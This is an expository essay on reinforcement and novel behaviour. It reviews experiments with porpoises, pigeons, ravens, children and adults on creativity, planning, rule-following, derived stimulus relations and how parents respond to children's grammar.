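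In a study published in 1969, Karen Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly planned to reward a porpoise named Hou for a new type of movement in each session. At first Hou mostly repeated what had worked before. When leaping out of the water stopped earning fish, she leapt in front of the trainer, swam in a large circle and came back to leap again, 25 times in twelve and a half minutes. On the 16th day of training, she became extremely active. She performed one type of flip 44 times, mixed with movements that had earned fish before and three that the trainers had never seen from her. New movements became much more common after that, and the trainers stopped after 33 sessions because they could no longer easily describe what she was doing.

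Many behaviour analysts cite this as proof that reinforcement can strengthen novelty itself. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, argues that the original report leaves this conclusion questionable. Pryor and Chase say that the trainers sometimes had to break their rule and reward old movements to keep Hou responding. Guddemi (2023), drawing on a later book by Pryor, adds that the trainers sometimes shaped a movement to stop her circling and sometimes gave her fish she had not earned. Animals also tend to vary their behaviour more when reward stops, and under the rule, movements that had earned Hou fish no longer did. Some of her new movements may therefore have come from frustration. The experiment had no comparison animal that received as many fish without having to do anything new.

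In 1985, Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer tested whether food could reinforce variation in pigeons' pecking. On each trial, a pigeon pecked two keys a total of eight times, in any order. In a demanding version, it got food only if its sequence of left and right pecks differed from each of its last 50. When pigeons got food just as often regardless of their sequence, they repeated themselves much more, so occasionally missing food could not explain all the variation. They also trained pigeons to vary their pecks when the keys were one colour and to repeat a fixed sequence when the keys were another.

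The pigeons could earn plenty of food by pecking roughly at random, without remembering their last 50 sequences, and this seems to be about what they did. Eight pecks at two keys can make 256 sequences, so a bird that pecked at random would avoid all of the last 50 with probability (255/256)⁵⁰, or about 82 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement can control how variable behaviour is, but the birds varied only the order of two familiar pecks. Pryor and Chase observe that an experiment recording only the closing of a switch cannot capture new movements like the dolphins'.

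In 1997, Kazuchika Manabe and colleagues rewarded budgerigars for calls that differed enough from their previous three. The birds altered their existing calls and joined them together in new ways. One bird met the requirement by pecking on the wall, which the experimenters had not planned and which worked only because of how their equipment detected new calls.

More recently, *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* reported that several of twelve bottlenose dolphins invented behaviours when trainers rewarded them for doing different things. The number and complexity of these behaviours varied a good deal between dolphins, as they had with Malia and Hou. Hou's movements were all within the normal range for her species, but Malia did some things the trainers had never seen any dolphin do. If an animal has earned fish for novelty, we have good reason to expect something new from it but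 little idea of what it will do.

### The pigeon and the banana

Köhler hung a banana out of reach of his chimpanzees and left a box nearby. Some moved the box under the banana and climbed on it, apparently after a moment of insight. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues gave pigeons a version of this problem with a small box and a toy banana.

The experimenters taught the birds the parts of the solution separately. A pigeon learned to push the box towards a green spot placed at different points around the chamber. It also learned to climb onto a box fixed under the banana and peck the banana for food. It got no food for jumping or flying at the banana, and this training continued until it stopped trying. They never rewarded it for pushing a box towards the banana.

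For the test they hung the banana out of reach, put the box somewhere else and removed the green spot. The three pigeons that had learned all the parts each looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then pushed the box towards the banana, stopped when it was underneath, climbed up and pecked the banana. Pigeons that had learned to climb and peck but not to push did not solve the problem. Pigeons that had learned to push the box but not towards a target moved it around aimlessly and did not solve the problem either.

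This is among the best evidence for the prediction claim. Epstein and colleagues knew which behaviour they had reinforced in each bird, the solution was new to every bird, and success or failure corresponded to differences in training. The groups were very small, but a bird is unlikely to push a box to the right place, stop there and climb on it by luck.

In *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*, Epstein (1987) explained how pigeons combine separate skills mainly by what he called resurgence. When behaviour that has recently worked stops working, other behaviour that once worked in similar circumstances tends to return. A pigeon that cannot reach the banana therefore starts pushing the box again. To explain why it pushes the box towards the banana, one must also assume that the banana takes over the role of the green spot, perhaps because both have been associated with food. Once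 the box is under the banana, the scene looks like the one in which the bird learned to climb, so it climbs. This explanation does not require the bird to know that it is moving the box in order to stand on it.

In 2014, Robert Cook and Catherine Fowler tested whether pigeons understood what the box was for. Their birds also solved the basic problem quickly on the first attempt. Cook and Fowler then offered them two boxes. The birds had earned the same rewards with both, but could stand on only one. A pigeon that understood the box's purpose should have moved that one, but the pigeons pushed both about equally and in no clear direction.

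The result fits Epstein's explanation well, since he had not supposed that the birds understood the problem, but it weakens any inference from pigeons to chimpanzees. Gordon Gallup, who devised the mirror test for self-recognition, had made a similar objection when Epstein and others trained pigeons to behave as if they recognised themselves in a mirror. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes him as saying that shaping one species to copy another's behaviour does not show that the behaviour arose in the same way in both. The article accepts this in principle but says there is virtually no evidence that pigeons and monkeys solve complex tasks differently.

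The box experiment also avoided the hardest part of explaining new behaviour by recombination, which is predicting which combination will occur. The birds had learned only a few relevant skills, and Epstein and colleagues had already discouraged the obvious alternative of flying at the banana. A pigeon with fifty skills would have many more ways to fail. The chimpanzees had to find the useful skills among everything they had ever learned, and Köhler had no full record of what they had learned.

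### Sorting pictures

Pigeons can also respond correctly to things they have never seen. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons many photographs and rewarded them for pecking only at those of people. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025) reports that the birds pecked at random at first but soon picked out the right pictures, even when something partly hid the person. They also did well with new photographs. Later researchers trained pigeons to distinguish cubist from impressionist paintings and, as *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* reports, to tell benign from malignant breast tissue in microscope images.

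A bird could sort new pictures correctly by using one or more features that tend to appear with people in photographs. Correct sorting therefore does not show that the bird has the concept a person would use. In 1988 Michael D'Amato and Paul Van Sant found that monkeys trained on a similar task often responded to pictures that had patches of red but no people, such as one of a slice of watermelon.

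Shared features cannot explain every case of generalisation. If a pigeon has learned to give the same response to two groups of pictures that look quite different, and then learns a new response to one group, it tends to give the new response to the other group as well. *Mechanisms of object recognition* reports that researchers have found this even with arbitrary sets of pictures that have nothing visible in common. The birds must have carried over the new response because of what they had learned about the pictures, which suggests that a reinforcement history can lead animals to treat things as similar, as well as to generalise between things that already look alike.

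In *The pigeon as a machine*, Brandon Turner and Edward Wasserman (2023) tried to find out how much of this sorting simple associative learning could explain. They used data from 24 pigeons that had learned to sort striped discs into two categories. The stripes varied in width and tilt. In the tasks that people find easiest, only one of these mattered. In other tasks the pigeons had to use both, and in the hardest the categories formed two rings, one inside the other, on a graph of width against tilt. For some birds, the experimenters also cut the rings into sections and divided them between the categories.

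Their model covers this graph with 400 points, each of which has a strength of association with category A and another with category B. When a disc appears, it activates each point by an amount *K*, which falls exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law. The model adds up the activated strengths for each category, and the probability that it chooses A is A's share of the total. After feedback, the strength *P* of each association changes by

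Δ*P* = *α*(*f* − *P*)*K*

where *α* is the learning rate and *f* is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other. This is the Rescorla–Wagner correction with a generalisation gradient added. If *α* is 0.2 and the correct answer is A, a point exactly where the disc lies gains 0.2 of A-strength on the first trial, and a point with half as much activation gains 0.1. Turner and Wasserman fitted only two numbers to each bird, the learning rate and the steepness of the gradient.

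The model matched the birds' learning closely in all four experiments. People learn much faster when only one feature matters, presumably because they can find a rule. Pigeons learned at about the same speed either way, and *Categorization* reports the same finding from an earlier experiment. This difference is a problem for the suggestion that other animals solve complex tasks much as pigeons do, at least if "other animals" includes people.

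The birds also behaved like the model when the experimenters changed the categories. Some discs kept their category, some switched to the other, and some were of a kind the birds had not seen. The pigeons did well from the start on discs that kept their category, began near chance on the unfamiliar ones and did far worse than chance on those that had switched. An animal that had found the new rule should have improved equally on all of them.

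After training with the rings, the birds were most accurate with new discs outside the outer ring or inside the inner one. They did better on these than on the discs they had trained with, an example of the peak shift that Spence had predicted. The model reproduces this because the points near such discs are strongly associated with one category and hardly at all with the other. Between the rings, where the associations conflict, the birds were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

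This account of responses to new stimuli is more exact than Skinner's, but Turner and Wasserman built in some of what the pigeons had to work out. The model receives each disc as two numbers, width and tilt, whereas a pigeon receives a pattern of light. In one experiment, four birds learned four tasks at once, with the background colour showing which task applied. The model has a separate set of associations for each colour, so it does not have to learn that the colour matters. Turner and Wasserman also tested only one associative model, and acknowledge that pigeons might use more sophisticated strategies in other conditions. In *The pigeon as a model of complex visual processing and category learning*, Wasserman and colleagues (2024) say that new models suggest associative learning for natural images too, which would partly answer the objection that the model is given its features ready-made.

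### Do ravens plan?

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens could plan. Their ravens had learned to get food by dropping a stone into an apparatus or by giving a bottle cap to a person. The researchers then let each raven choose between the useful object and three useless ones, and made it wait 15 minutes, or in one experiment 17 hours, before it could use what it had chosen. The ravens usually chose the useful object, even when they could have had a small piece of food immediately. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call had reported similar results with bonobos and orangutans in 2006.

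Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a model that stores two kinds of value. One is the value of doing something in a given situation, such as picking up the stone. The other is the value of the situation or object itself, which makes it a conditioned reinforcer like the sound of Skinner's food tray. If an act leads from situation *S* to situation *S′*, the value *w* of *S* changes by

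Δ*w*(*S*) = *α*[*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *w*(*S*)]

where *u* is the inborn value of what comes next and *α* is the learning rate. The value of the act changes by the same rule.

Lind gave the food a value of 6 and set *α* at 0.2. If the learned values start from zero, the first successful trial raises the apparatus's value to 1.2 but adds nothing to the stone's, because the apparatus had no value when the raven picked the stone up. The stone's value rises to 0.24 on the second trial and about 0.62 on the third. After enough trials it exceeds the value of the small piece of food, so the simulated raven takes the stone and appears to show self-control. When Lind removed the values of objects and kept only those of acts, the simulated ravens increasingly took the small piece of food, because picking up a stone never brings food immediately and so never becomes worth doing without conditioned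 reinforcement.

The simulation also produced worse results for the apes than for the ravens. The ravens had at least 35 training trials with the bottle cap and had learned beforehand that the other objects were useless. The apes had as few as five trials with one of their tools and no such experience with the useless objects. Lind also noted that the animals kept earning food for correct choices during the tests, so they could still learn the right answer while being tested.

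Lind concluded that nobody could rule out an associative explanation, which is a fair reading of his results, but he did not show that the explanation is correct. He had to guess how often the ravens had handled the useless objects, and he assumed that the animals already knew how to hold things and move between rooms. The model also did less well on a control test that Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out conditioning. In that test, two new apes got food for bringing back the right tool but did not have to use it. They brought it on only two of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation. Lind said that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would reduce the gap, but that means adjusting the model after seeing the result.

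The dispute is partly about what counts as planning. Replying to other critics in 2018, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal cannot currently perceive, in an area where it has no inherited predisposition. Lind's model meets this definition, although it cannot imagine a future or compare possible outcomes. *Great apes can defer exchange* is more cautious about a similar experiment, noting that the apes may have chosen an object just because they had so often earned food with it.

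A 2020 experiment by Markus Boeckle and colleagues made that explanation harder to apply. They showed New Caledonian crows an apparatus with food in it, waited five minutes, then let them choose from five objects. Ten minutes later the crows could use their chosen object on the apparatus. The crows chose the right tool for the apparatus they had seen over a less attractive food and other tools that had been useful before. A single value for each tool cannot explain this, because the best tool depended on which apparatus the crow had seen. An associative model could treat the memory of the apparatus as another cue, much as configural cues let the Rescorla–Wagner rule handle combinations. But it would also have to explain how the crow kept that memory for five minutes and connected it with the right tool.

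## Experiments on people: instructions and untrained relations

People can talk about the experiment they are in, which pigeons and crows cannot. Adults on reinforcement schedules designed for animals often behaved quite differently from the animals, apparently because they told themselves how the schedule worked. Unlike most animals, people who had learned a few connections between words and pictures could also make many more without being taught them.

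### Waiting for the next reward

Skinner's pigeons pecked faster and faster towards the end of a fixed interval, although the schedule did not require this. *Marc Richelle (1930–2021) and the Study of Temporal Regulation of Behaviour* notes that most species do the same after a few hours, often pausing for a long time before they start responding. If the experimenter lengthens the interval, the animals pause for longer and respond less often.

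Adults rarely do this. *Timing Behavior and Development* (Lejeune and Richelle, 1990) reports that some adults respond fast throughout the interval and keep the same rate whatever its length, while others wait and respond only once or a few times near the end. Their reinforcement history has some effect. Weiner found in 1965 that people responded fast on the interval schedule if an earlier schedule had rewarded them for a set number of responses, and slowly if it had rewarded only widely spaced ones. But in 1967 Lippman and Meyer produced the same difference just by giving people different instructions. When the instructions said very little, both patterns appeared, and people's descriptions of the task matched the pattern they had adopted.

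The difference might come from the procedure, since a pigeon has to stop pecking to eat, while a person can keep responding as points appear on a screen. In 1977 Matthews and colleagues gave people minimal instructions, shaped the response and used reinforcers that they had to stop and collect. Some people then responded like animals, but the results varied widely, even for the same person.

The British psychologist Fergus Lowe had more success in 1979, when he arranged for each response to light up a clock briefly. People now paused and then responded more and more often. The length of the pause, *Y*, depended on the interval, *X*, in much the same way for people, pigeons and rats:

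*Y* = *kX*ⁿ

Here *k* was between 1.2 and 1.8 and *n* between 0.63 and 0.81. With *k* at 1.5 and *n* at 0.7, the pause would be about 7.5 seconds for a 10-second interval and 20 seconds for a 40-second one. Holland's dial-watchers had behaved similarly. But people waiting for a train also look at the clock more often as the time approaches, so the matching curves do not prove that people and pigeons responded for the same reason.

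A 1988 experiment by Bailey and Lowe is harder to explain in this way. They told adults to earn points by using a computer keyboard, but the points depended on movements of the swivel chair the adults were sitting on. The keyboard responses were disorderly, while the chair movements followed the animal pattern of a pause and then a burst. Afterwards, none of the adults could say what had earned the points. If the result replicates, it suggests that adults who have no theory about what they are doing still respond to schedules as animals do.

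### Before and after children learn to talk

In *The role of verbal behavior in human learning*, Lowe, Beasty and Bentall (1983) tested two infants, aged 9 and 10 months, who were too young to tell themselves how a schedule works. Each sat in front of a large cylinder, and touching it brought music or food at intervals of 10 to 50 seconds. Both infants paused and then touched the cylinder faster and faster, pausing longer when the interval was longer.

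The same researchers then compared four age groups in *The Role of Verbal Behavior in Human Learning* (Bentall, Lowe and Beasty, 1985). They found that only the infants behaved like animals. Children between five and nine responded either fast or slowly, as adults do. The slow responders said that the reward depended on time, and some of them counted out the interval before responding. Children between two and a half and four fell between the infants and the older children.

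This fits the idea that speech changes how people respond to reinforcement, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of speech from that of everything else that develops in those years, such as memory and self-control. Age can affect performance even without speech. Lejeune and Richelle describe an experiment in which rats aged 20 days, three months and two years worked on a 60-second interval, and the youngest developed the clearest pattern. Infants also vary more than the first two suggested, as some children between 9 and 23 months pause only briefly and then respond at a steady high rate.

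Being able to talk is probably not enough either. In an experiment that rewarded responses of a certain duration, the younger children talked after almost every trial but rarely mentioned timing, and their remarks were almost unrelated to their performance. Eleven-year-olds behaved more like adults. A child may therefore need to describe the task correctly, and use that description, before talking affects performance.

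Reed (2020), in *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, tried to stop adults from instructing themselves. In the first experiment, 40 students earned points by pressing a space bar. Each press cost one point and had a 1 in 10, 1 in 30 or 1 in 60 chance of earning 60, so on average a press gained five points, gained one or broke even. Students with nothing else to do sensibly pressed less as the odds got worse. Those who had to count backwards aloud in sevens pressed most at 1 in 30, as animals tend to. Counting takes up attention as well as speech, so the loss of either could explain the difference.

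The animals' behaviour is itself not fully understood. Baum (2025), in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View*, says researchers have long puzzled over why animals respond differently on interval and ratio schedules. He argues that earlier explanations failed because they had no mechanism or considered one response at a time, and he offers a model based on rates of activity and food over longer periods.

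### Instructions that stop being true

In the 1960s Skinner distinguished behaviour shaped by its consequences from behaviour governed by rules. He defined a rule as a stimulus that describes which acts have which consequences. For example, an experienced cook adjusts a sauce because of how earlier sauces turned out, whereas a beginner who has never made sauce follows a recipe, and may produce one that tastes the same.

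Rules therefore account for much behaviour that nobody has reinforced. Skinner attributed this to reinforcement, arguing that people follow new instructions because they were reinforced for following earlier ones. This is plausible, but it assumes that people can understand an instruction they have never heard, which was one of Chomsky's main objections.

If following instructions is itself reinforced behaviour, people should stop when it harms them enough. *Contingency-shaped and rule-governed behavior* (Galizio, 1979) found some support for this in experiments where people responded to avoid losses. They often followed inaccurate instructions when this did them no noticeable harm, but stopped following them when it led to losses.

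Some people keep following an instruction after it has stopped serving them. In *Rule-Governed Behavior and Sensitivity to Changing Consequences of Responding* (1986), Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues had people press a button to move a light through a maze and earn points towards money prizes. For two minutes every 18th press counted, and for the next two a press counted only after a gap of at least six seconds. The researchers told some people to press fast and others to press slowly. In a second experiment, they gave these instructions with lights, which they later turned off for half the people. Some people kept following the instructions even after experiencing consequences that would otherwise have led them to respond differently.

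An instruction can also keep people from discovering the consequences of acting differently. Someone who always presses fast, as instructed, will never find out that waiting works. But this cannot explain why some people keep following the instruction after they find out. Hayes and colleagues suggested that these people are also responding to a social consequence, because others have approved when they did as they were told and disapproved when they did not. This explanation stays within Skinner's framework, although the approval happened outside the laboratory and nobody recorded it.

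*The rule-based insensitivity effect* (Kissi, Harte and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments on rules that start out true and then become false. In one task, people saw a group of symbols such as TTT and chose between TT%, T%% and %%%. At first they earned points for choosing the group most like TTT, and later for choosing the one least like it. Some people received a correct instruction at the start, while others worked out the answer by trial and error.

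The reviewers searched 1,464 records and found 21 suitable experiments, 11 of which had an uninstructed group for comparison. In all 11, instructed people were more likely to stick to the old behaviour. If instructions had no effect, all 11 results would be in this direction by chance about once in 2,000 times. However, the reviewers counted only published articles and did not require each difference to be statistically significant.

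Kissi and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because none of the experiments checked whether the uninstructed people had made up similar rules for themselves. Such rules would normally make the groups more alike, so they are a poor explanation for the difference between them. They are a more serious problem for the claim that the uninstructed people learned from consequences alone. The instructed people had probably also earned more points for the old behaviour before the change, because they knew what to do from the start, and this extra reinforcement could have made them slower to give it up.

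Ruiz Méndez (2024), in *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice*, gave people two rules to follow, one of which earned about six times as many rewards a minute as the other. When given a choice, people favoured the rule that had earned more, though the data are preliminary. Reinforcement can therefore affect which rule people choose, even if they respond to a schedule mainly through what they tell themselves about it.

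### Relations that nobody trained

In 1971 the American psychologist Murray Sidman worked with a 17-year-old boy who had a severe learning disability and could not read. The boy could name pictures and point to the right picture when he heard a word. Sidman taught him to choose the printed word that matched a spoken word. The boy could then match the printed words to the pictures and read many of the words aloud, although nobody had taught him either skill.

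The printed word "cat" looks nothing like a cat, so stimulus generalisation cannot explain how the boy matched them. What connected them was the spoken word, which he had learned to match with each. Sidman and William Tailby (1982) called stimuli that become interchangeable in this way equivalent, and borrowed three tests from mathematics:

- Reflexivity: the learner matches each stimulus to itself without training, A with A.
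- Symmetry: after learning to choose B when shown A, the learner chooses A when shown B.
- Transitivity: after learning to choose B when shown A, and C when shown B, the learner chooses C when shown A.

Reinforcement for choosing B after A gives no obvious reason to choose A after B. A rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on does not expect the light to come on whenever it presses the lever. If a relation appears on a test without having been trained, psychologists call it a derived relation.

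A little training can produce many derived relations. A class of *n* stimuli contains *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of different stimuli. The smallest number of trained pairs that can connect them all is *n* − 1, which leaves

*n*(*n* − 1) − (*n* − 1) = (*n* − 1)²

Six stimuli form 30 ordered pairs, so training five can yield 25 more. Five of these are the trained pairs reversed, and the other 20 require the learner to combine at least two trained pairs. A seventh stimulus adds one trained pair and 11 derived ones.

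Sidman and Tailby tested this with eight children and three classes of four stimuli. *A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes* describes the training. Each class had a spoken Greek letter name, A, and three printed letters, B, C and D. The children learned to choose B and C when they heard A, and C when they saw D, which made nine trained relations across the three classes. To choose D on hearing A, a child had to combine A–C with the reverse of D–C. Most of the children passed tests of this kind, even though they had never earned anything for choosing D.

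Therapists have since used the method with people who have memory problems, for example to help them reconnect faces with names. The evidence that it works is still thin. Of the 14 reports in *Identity Matching and Stimulus Equivalence Learning Paradigms for Memory Rehabilitation*, seven were about a single person and only one was a randomised comparison of groups.

### Can animals derive relations?

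In 1982 Sidman and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys, baboons and five-year-old children to match pairs of stimuli, then tested them for symmetry. The children generally passed, but the monkeys and baboons did not, although they had learned the pairs. Most other attempts to show symmetry in animals in the following years also failed.

Experimenters usually test for derived relations with unrewarded trials mixed among rewarded ones, as *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* explains. If they rewarded correct answers, the animal could learn the reversed pair during the test. The same article reports that baboons learn something about which stimuli go together, regardless of order, and something about the order, so the early failures may have given too simple a picture.

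Animals can also fail a symmetry test because of its layout. In training, A usually appears in the middle and B at the side, but the test swaps them. A pigeon may treat red in the middle and red on the left as two different stimuli. If so, it fails because it has never seen the test stimuli, and the experiment provides little evidence about symmetry.

Frank and Wasserman avoided this by showing pigeons both pictures in the same place, one after the other. Pecking at the second picture brought food only if the two belonged together. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* reports that the birds were more likely to show symmetry if they had also learned to peck when a picture followed itself.

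Peter Urcuioli explained why this extra training might help. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking when a triangle follows red, and when a square follows green. In Urcuioli's theory, the bird groups "red first" with "triangle second", but treats "triangle first" as a separate stimulus. If the bird also gets food for pecking when red follows red and when a triangle follows a triangle, it groups "red first" with "red second", and "triangle first" with "triangle second". These groups share members, so all four stimuli end up in one group, and the bird should peck when red follows a triangle.

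The theory also predicts that different training can produce the opposite of symmetry. Suppose the bird still gets food when a colour follows itself, but with shapes it gets food only when the second differs from the first. "Square first" is now connected to "triangle second", and so to red. The bird should therefore peck when red follows a square, and Urcuioli found this in 2008. If the bird gets food for mismatched colours as well as mismatched shapes, the two reversals cancel out and the theory predicts symmetry, which Campos and colleagues found.

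These results strongly suggest that ordinary reinforcement can produce symmetry in pigeons, but only with carefully chosen training. Two other groups, led by Bruce and Prichard, got results that conflict with Frank and Wasserman's. Even where the theory works, the pigeons' symmetry depends on which other pairs they have learned. A person who learns that "chien" means "dog", by contrast, knows the French for "dog" without extra training on pairs of identical words.

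A California sea lion called Rio produced the most impressive result. In 1993 Ronald Schusterman and David Kastak reported that she had learned 30 sets of three shapes and usually chose correctly the first time she saw new combinations of them. But they had taught her the reversed pairs for 12 of the sets before testing her on the other 18, so she may have learned from examples that pairs are reversible. Critics also objected that she received fish for correct choices during the tests, although this could not explain her success on first trials.

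### Is relating things a learned act?

Relational frame theory, which the American psychologist Steven Hayes and the Irish psychologist Dermot Barnes-Holmes did most to develop, takes results like Rio's as a model for human language. A parent holds up a ball, says "ball" and praises the child for repeating it. At other times the parent says "Where's the ball?" and praises the child for finding it. After many such exchanges with different objects, the child learns to treat the relation between a name and its object as reversible. A child who learns a new name in one direction can then use it in the other without further training.

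The theory's main claim is therefore that deriving relations is itself an operant, which reinforcement strengthens like any other. The theory extends this claim to relations such as "opposite" and "more than", each of which has its own pattern. If A is the opposite of B and B is the opposite of C, then A is the same as C. If A is more than B, then B is less than A. The learner uses a word such as "more" as a cue for which pattern to apply, and the relation can then change how the learner responds to the things it connects. A child who likes a small coin may come to prefer a different coin after hearing that the other one buys more.

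Experiments with children give the theory some support. In 2001 Yvonne Barnes-Holmes and colleagues found that most of the four- and five-year-olds they tested failed to reverse a newly learned relation between an action and an object. After practice in both directions with other pairs, they could reverse pairs they had learned in one direction only. In 2004 the same group asked three children to choose between paper coins after hearing which would buy more sweets. The children failed at first, but after training with many sets of coins they succeeded with new ones.

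The most direct test of whether deriving relations is an operant is to reward the wrong answers. Healy, Barnes-Holmes and Smeets did roughly this with adults in 2000. They trained people on successive sets of nonsense stimuli and gave them feedback after each test, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. People then changed how they derived relations in new sets to fit the feedback on earlier ones. Reinforcement can clearly control whether people give the answers that follow from their training. But adults who can already derive the right answer could tell themselves to give the other one, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement created the ability to derive relations.

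Derived relations may also help to explain how people follow new instructions. *A Functional Contextual Account of Background Knowledge in Categorization* describes an experiment in which some people were given a rule directly, some were given a rule that depended on a relation they had to derive, and some were given no rule. People with the direct rule stuck to it longest, but those with the derived rule persisted for longer than people with no rule. The derived-rule group had never been rewarded for obeying that exact instruction, and one part of it had acquired its meaning indirectly.

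Critics say the theory gives a new name to the ability it is supposed to explain. All lever presses move the lever, but correct answers about names, coins and Greek letters share no such effect. They belong together only because each follows from what the learner was taught, and recognising what follows is the ability to be explained. Palmer, who had no wish to defend Chomsky, complained in a 2004 review that the theory had plenty of data but no principle to explain them.

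Supporters can reply that Harlow's learning sets raise a similar difficulty, yet nobody doubts that monkeys learn them from many rewarded problems. Relational frame theory also makes the testable prediction that practice on some examples should improve performance on new ones. But it does not specify how many examples a learner needs, or explain why a child manages with so few when pigeons can complete thousands of matching trials without showing symmetry.

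Language is clearly related to equivalence. In 1986 Devany, Hayes and Nelson taught the same relations to three groups of four young children. All the children who could use language passed the equivalence test, including those with learning disabilities, and none of the children without language did. Pauline Horne and Fergus Lowe argued in 1996 that naming produces equivalence, because a child who gives two things the same name will treat them alike. Relational frame theorists hold instead that naming is one of the kinds of relating that children learn. The 1986 result fits both explanations, and also the possibility that some other ability underlies both language and equivalence.

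The training experiments show that rewarded examples can help children who fail these tests. To establish that children usually acquire the ability this way, researchers would also need records of how often parents reward both directions of a relation before a child starts reversing new ones.

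## Children's speech and language models: what feedback learners get

Skinner and Chomsky disagreed about how children learn to speak, but neither had records of how parents respond to what young children say. The psychologist Roger Brown began collecting such records at Harvard in 1962. These records suggest that parents seldom reward good grammar as such, though their reactions to good and bad grammar differ in subtler ways. Language models are a useful comparison because they learn grammar from text before any training with rewards.

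### What parents approve of

Brown studied three children, whom he called Adam, Eve and Sarah. *Roger Brown*, Pinker's (1998) obituary of his former teacher, describes how Brown and his students visited the children at home every week or two for several years and taped and transcribed their ordinary conversation. Scientists such as Darwin had kept diaries of their own children's speech, but Brown's tapes also preserved unremarkable remarks and the parents' replies.

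In 1970 Brown and Camille Hanlon used the transcripts to test Skinner's claim that grammatical sentences are operants. They looked for parents' approval, such as "That's right", and disapproval, such as "No", and checked whether the child's preceding sentence was grammatical. Parents approved of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at similar rates. Their responses depended instead on whether the sentence was true. When Eve said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother answered "That's right". Another parent corrected a grammatical remark about a Walt Disney programme because the child had named the wrong day.

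Brown and Hanlon found that parents understood ungrammatical sentences about as well as grammatical ones, which suggests that good grammar did not reward children by helping them get what they wanted. Pinker adds that children learn to say "She can sing, can't she?" although "right?" or "eh?" would serve the same purpose with much simpler grammar. Brown and Hanlon also remarked that parents who reward truth and ignore grammar should raise honest adults who speak ungrammatically, but their children usually grow up to speak grammatically and are not especially honest.

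Three children are a small sample, but Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman found the same pattern among 40 mothers of children aged two to five in *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (1984). The mothers' explicit approval did not depend on grammar. These results are strong evidence against the claim that parents shape grammar by praising it, at least in the families that researchers have recorded.

Kenneth Wexler saw a further problem in Brown and Hanlon's results. Suppose a child notices that people say both "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball", and concludes that every such verb can be used both ways. She may then say "Someone laughed the man". Hearing more correct sentences will never directly contradict her rule, because they don't show her which other sentences are ungrammatical. She seems to need negative evidence, meaning information that a string of words is not a sentence. If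 parents do not provide it, something in the child must prevent or undo the mistake, and many linguists took this as support for inborn grammar.

### Corrections that parents do not intend

Parents may provide negative evidence without saying "No". Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found that mothers of two-year-olds repeated ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones. Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, looked more closely at four mothers talking to their two-year-olds. They argued that a child who wants something will notice any reply that delays the conversation. A question such as "What?" could therefore work as mild disapproval, and continuing the conversation as approval.

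On average, only 3 per cent of the mothers' immediate replies were explicit corrections, but 26 per cent were requests for clarification. All four mothers usually continued the conversation after a well-formed utterance, and three of them most often asked for clarification after an ill-formed one. Explicit approval was, if anything, slightly more common after mistakes. For example, one child said "some-by-body took it outside" and heard "Somebody took it outside", followed by "Yeah, it's all gone".

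These figures bear on grammar only indirectly, because Demetras and colleagues also counted mispronounced and unfinished utterances as ill-formed. When a child said "hat" and his mother asked "She has a hat on?", she might have been unsure of the word, the grammar or what he wanted. Six judges could reliably agree on the source of such confusions only when it was pronunciation. A two-year-old would presumably find the source at least as hard to identify.

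Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, argued that feedback of this kind is too noisy to be much use. Suppose a mother asks for clarification after 40 per cent of ungrammatical sentences and 20 per cent of grammatical ones. If her child thinks a sentence is equally likely to be right or wrong, a question raises the chance that it is wrong to 67 per cent, and a reply without a question lowers it to 43 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of a mistake, the child would have to say the same sentence nearly 30 times on average. Marcus estimated from published figures that a child would need more than 85 attempts. He added that no type of feedback reaches all children at all ages for all kinds of mistake.

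Marcus also thought that some of the reported patterns result from how researchers define parents' replies. For example, Demetras and colleagues found that parents' exact repetitions mostly followed well-formed utterances. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so they will rarely repeat a child's mistake word for word, whether or not they are reacting to it.

His estimate assumes that the child tests one sentence at a time. To learn whether "goed" is a word, a child can combine the replies to every sentence in which she has used it, so she may need to repeat each sentence far fewer times. Some replies are also much more informative than "What?". A recast repeats what the child meant in corrected form, such as "You went outside?" after "I goed outside". Parents restate correct sentences too, but in 2003 Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark reported that the parents of five children learning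 English or French restated mistakes more often than correct utterances.

Children still have to make use of these corrections. In 1997 Matthew Saxton taught five-year-olds invented verbs with irregular past tenses. They learned a form better when the experimenter supplied it immediately after their mistake than when he used it in conversation. This shows that children can learn from recasts, which differ from rewards such as praise because they give the child the correct form rather than only a judgement of how well she did.

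Recasts also cannot be necessary everywhere. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* notes that adults in some cultures do not speak directly to children until the children begin to talk, yet typically developing children there still learn their language. Before children talk, they have no sentences for adults to recast, but they still hear other people speaking.

### "Wugs" and "goed"

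In 1958 Jean Berko, a student of Brown's, tested whether children could add endings to words they had never heard. She showed about 80 children, aged four to seven, a picture of a birdlike creature and said, "This is a wug." She then showed them two of the creatures, said, "There are two...", and let them finish the sentence. About nine in ten said "wugs".

No one could have rewarded these children for saying "wugs", and they could not have copied it, whereas a child who says "the boy's hat" may have heard the phrase before. The test shows that children do not learn every plural separately, but not how they learned to add the ending. Skinner could say that adults had reinforced the frame "two ___s" with many other words.

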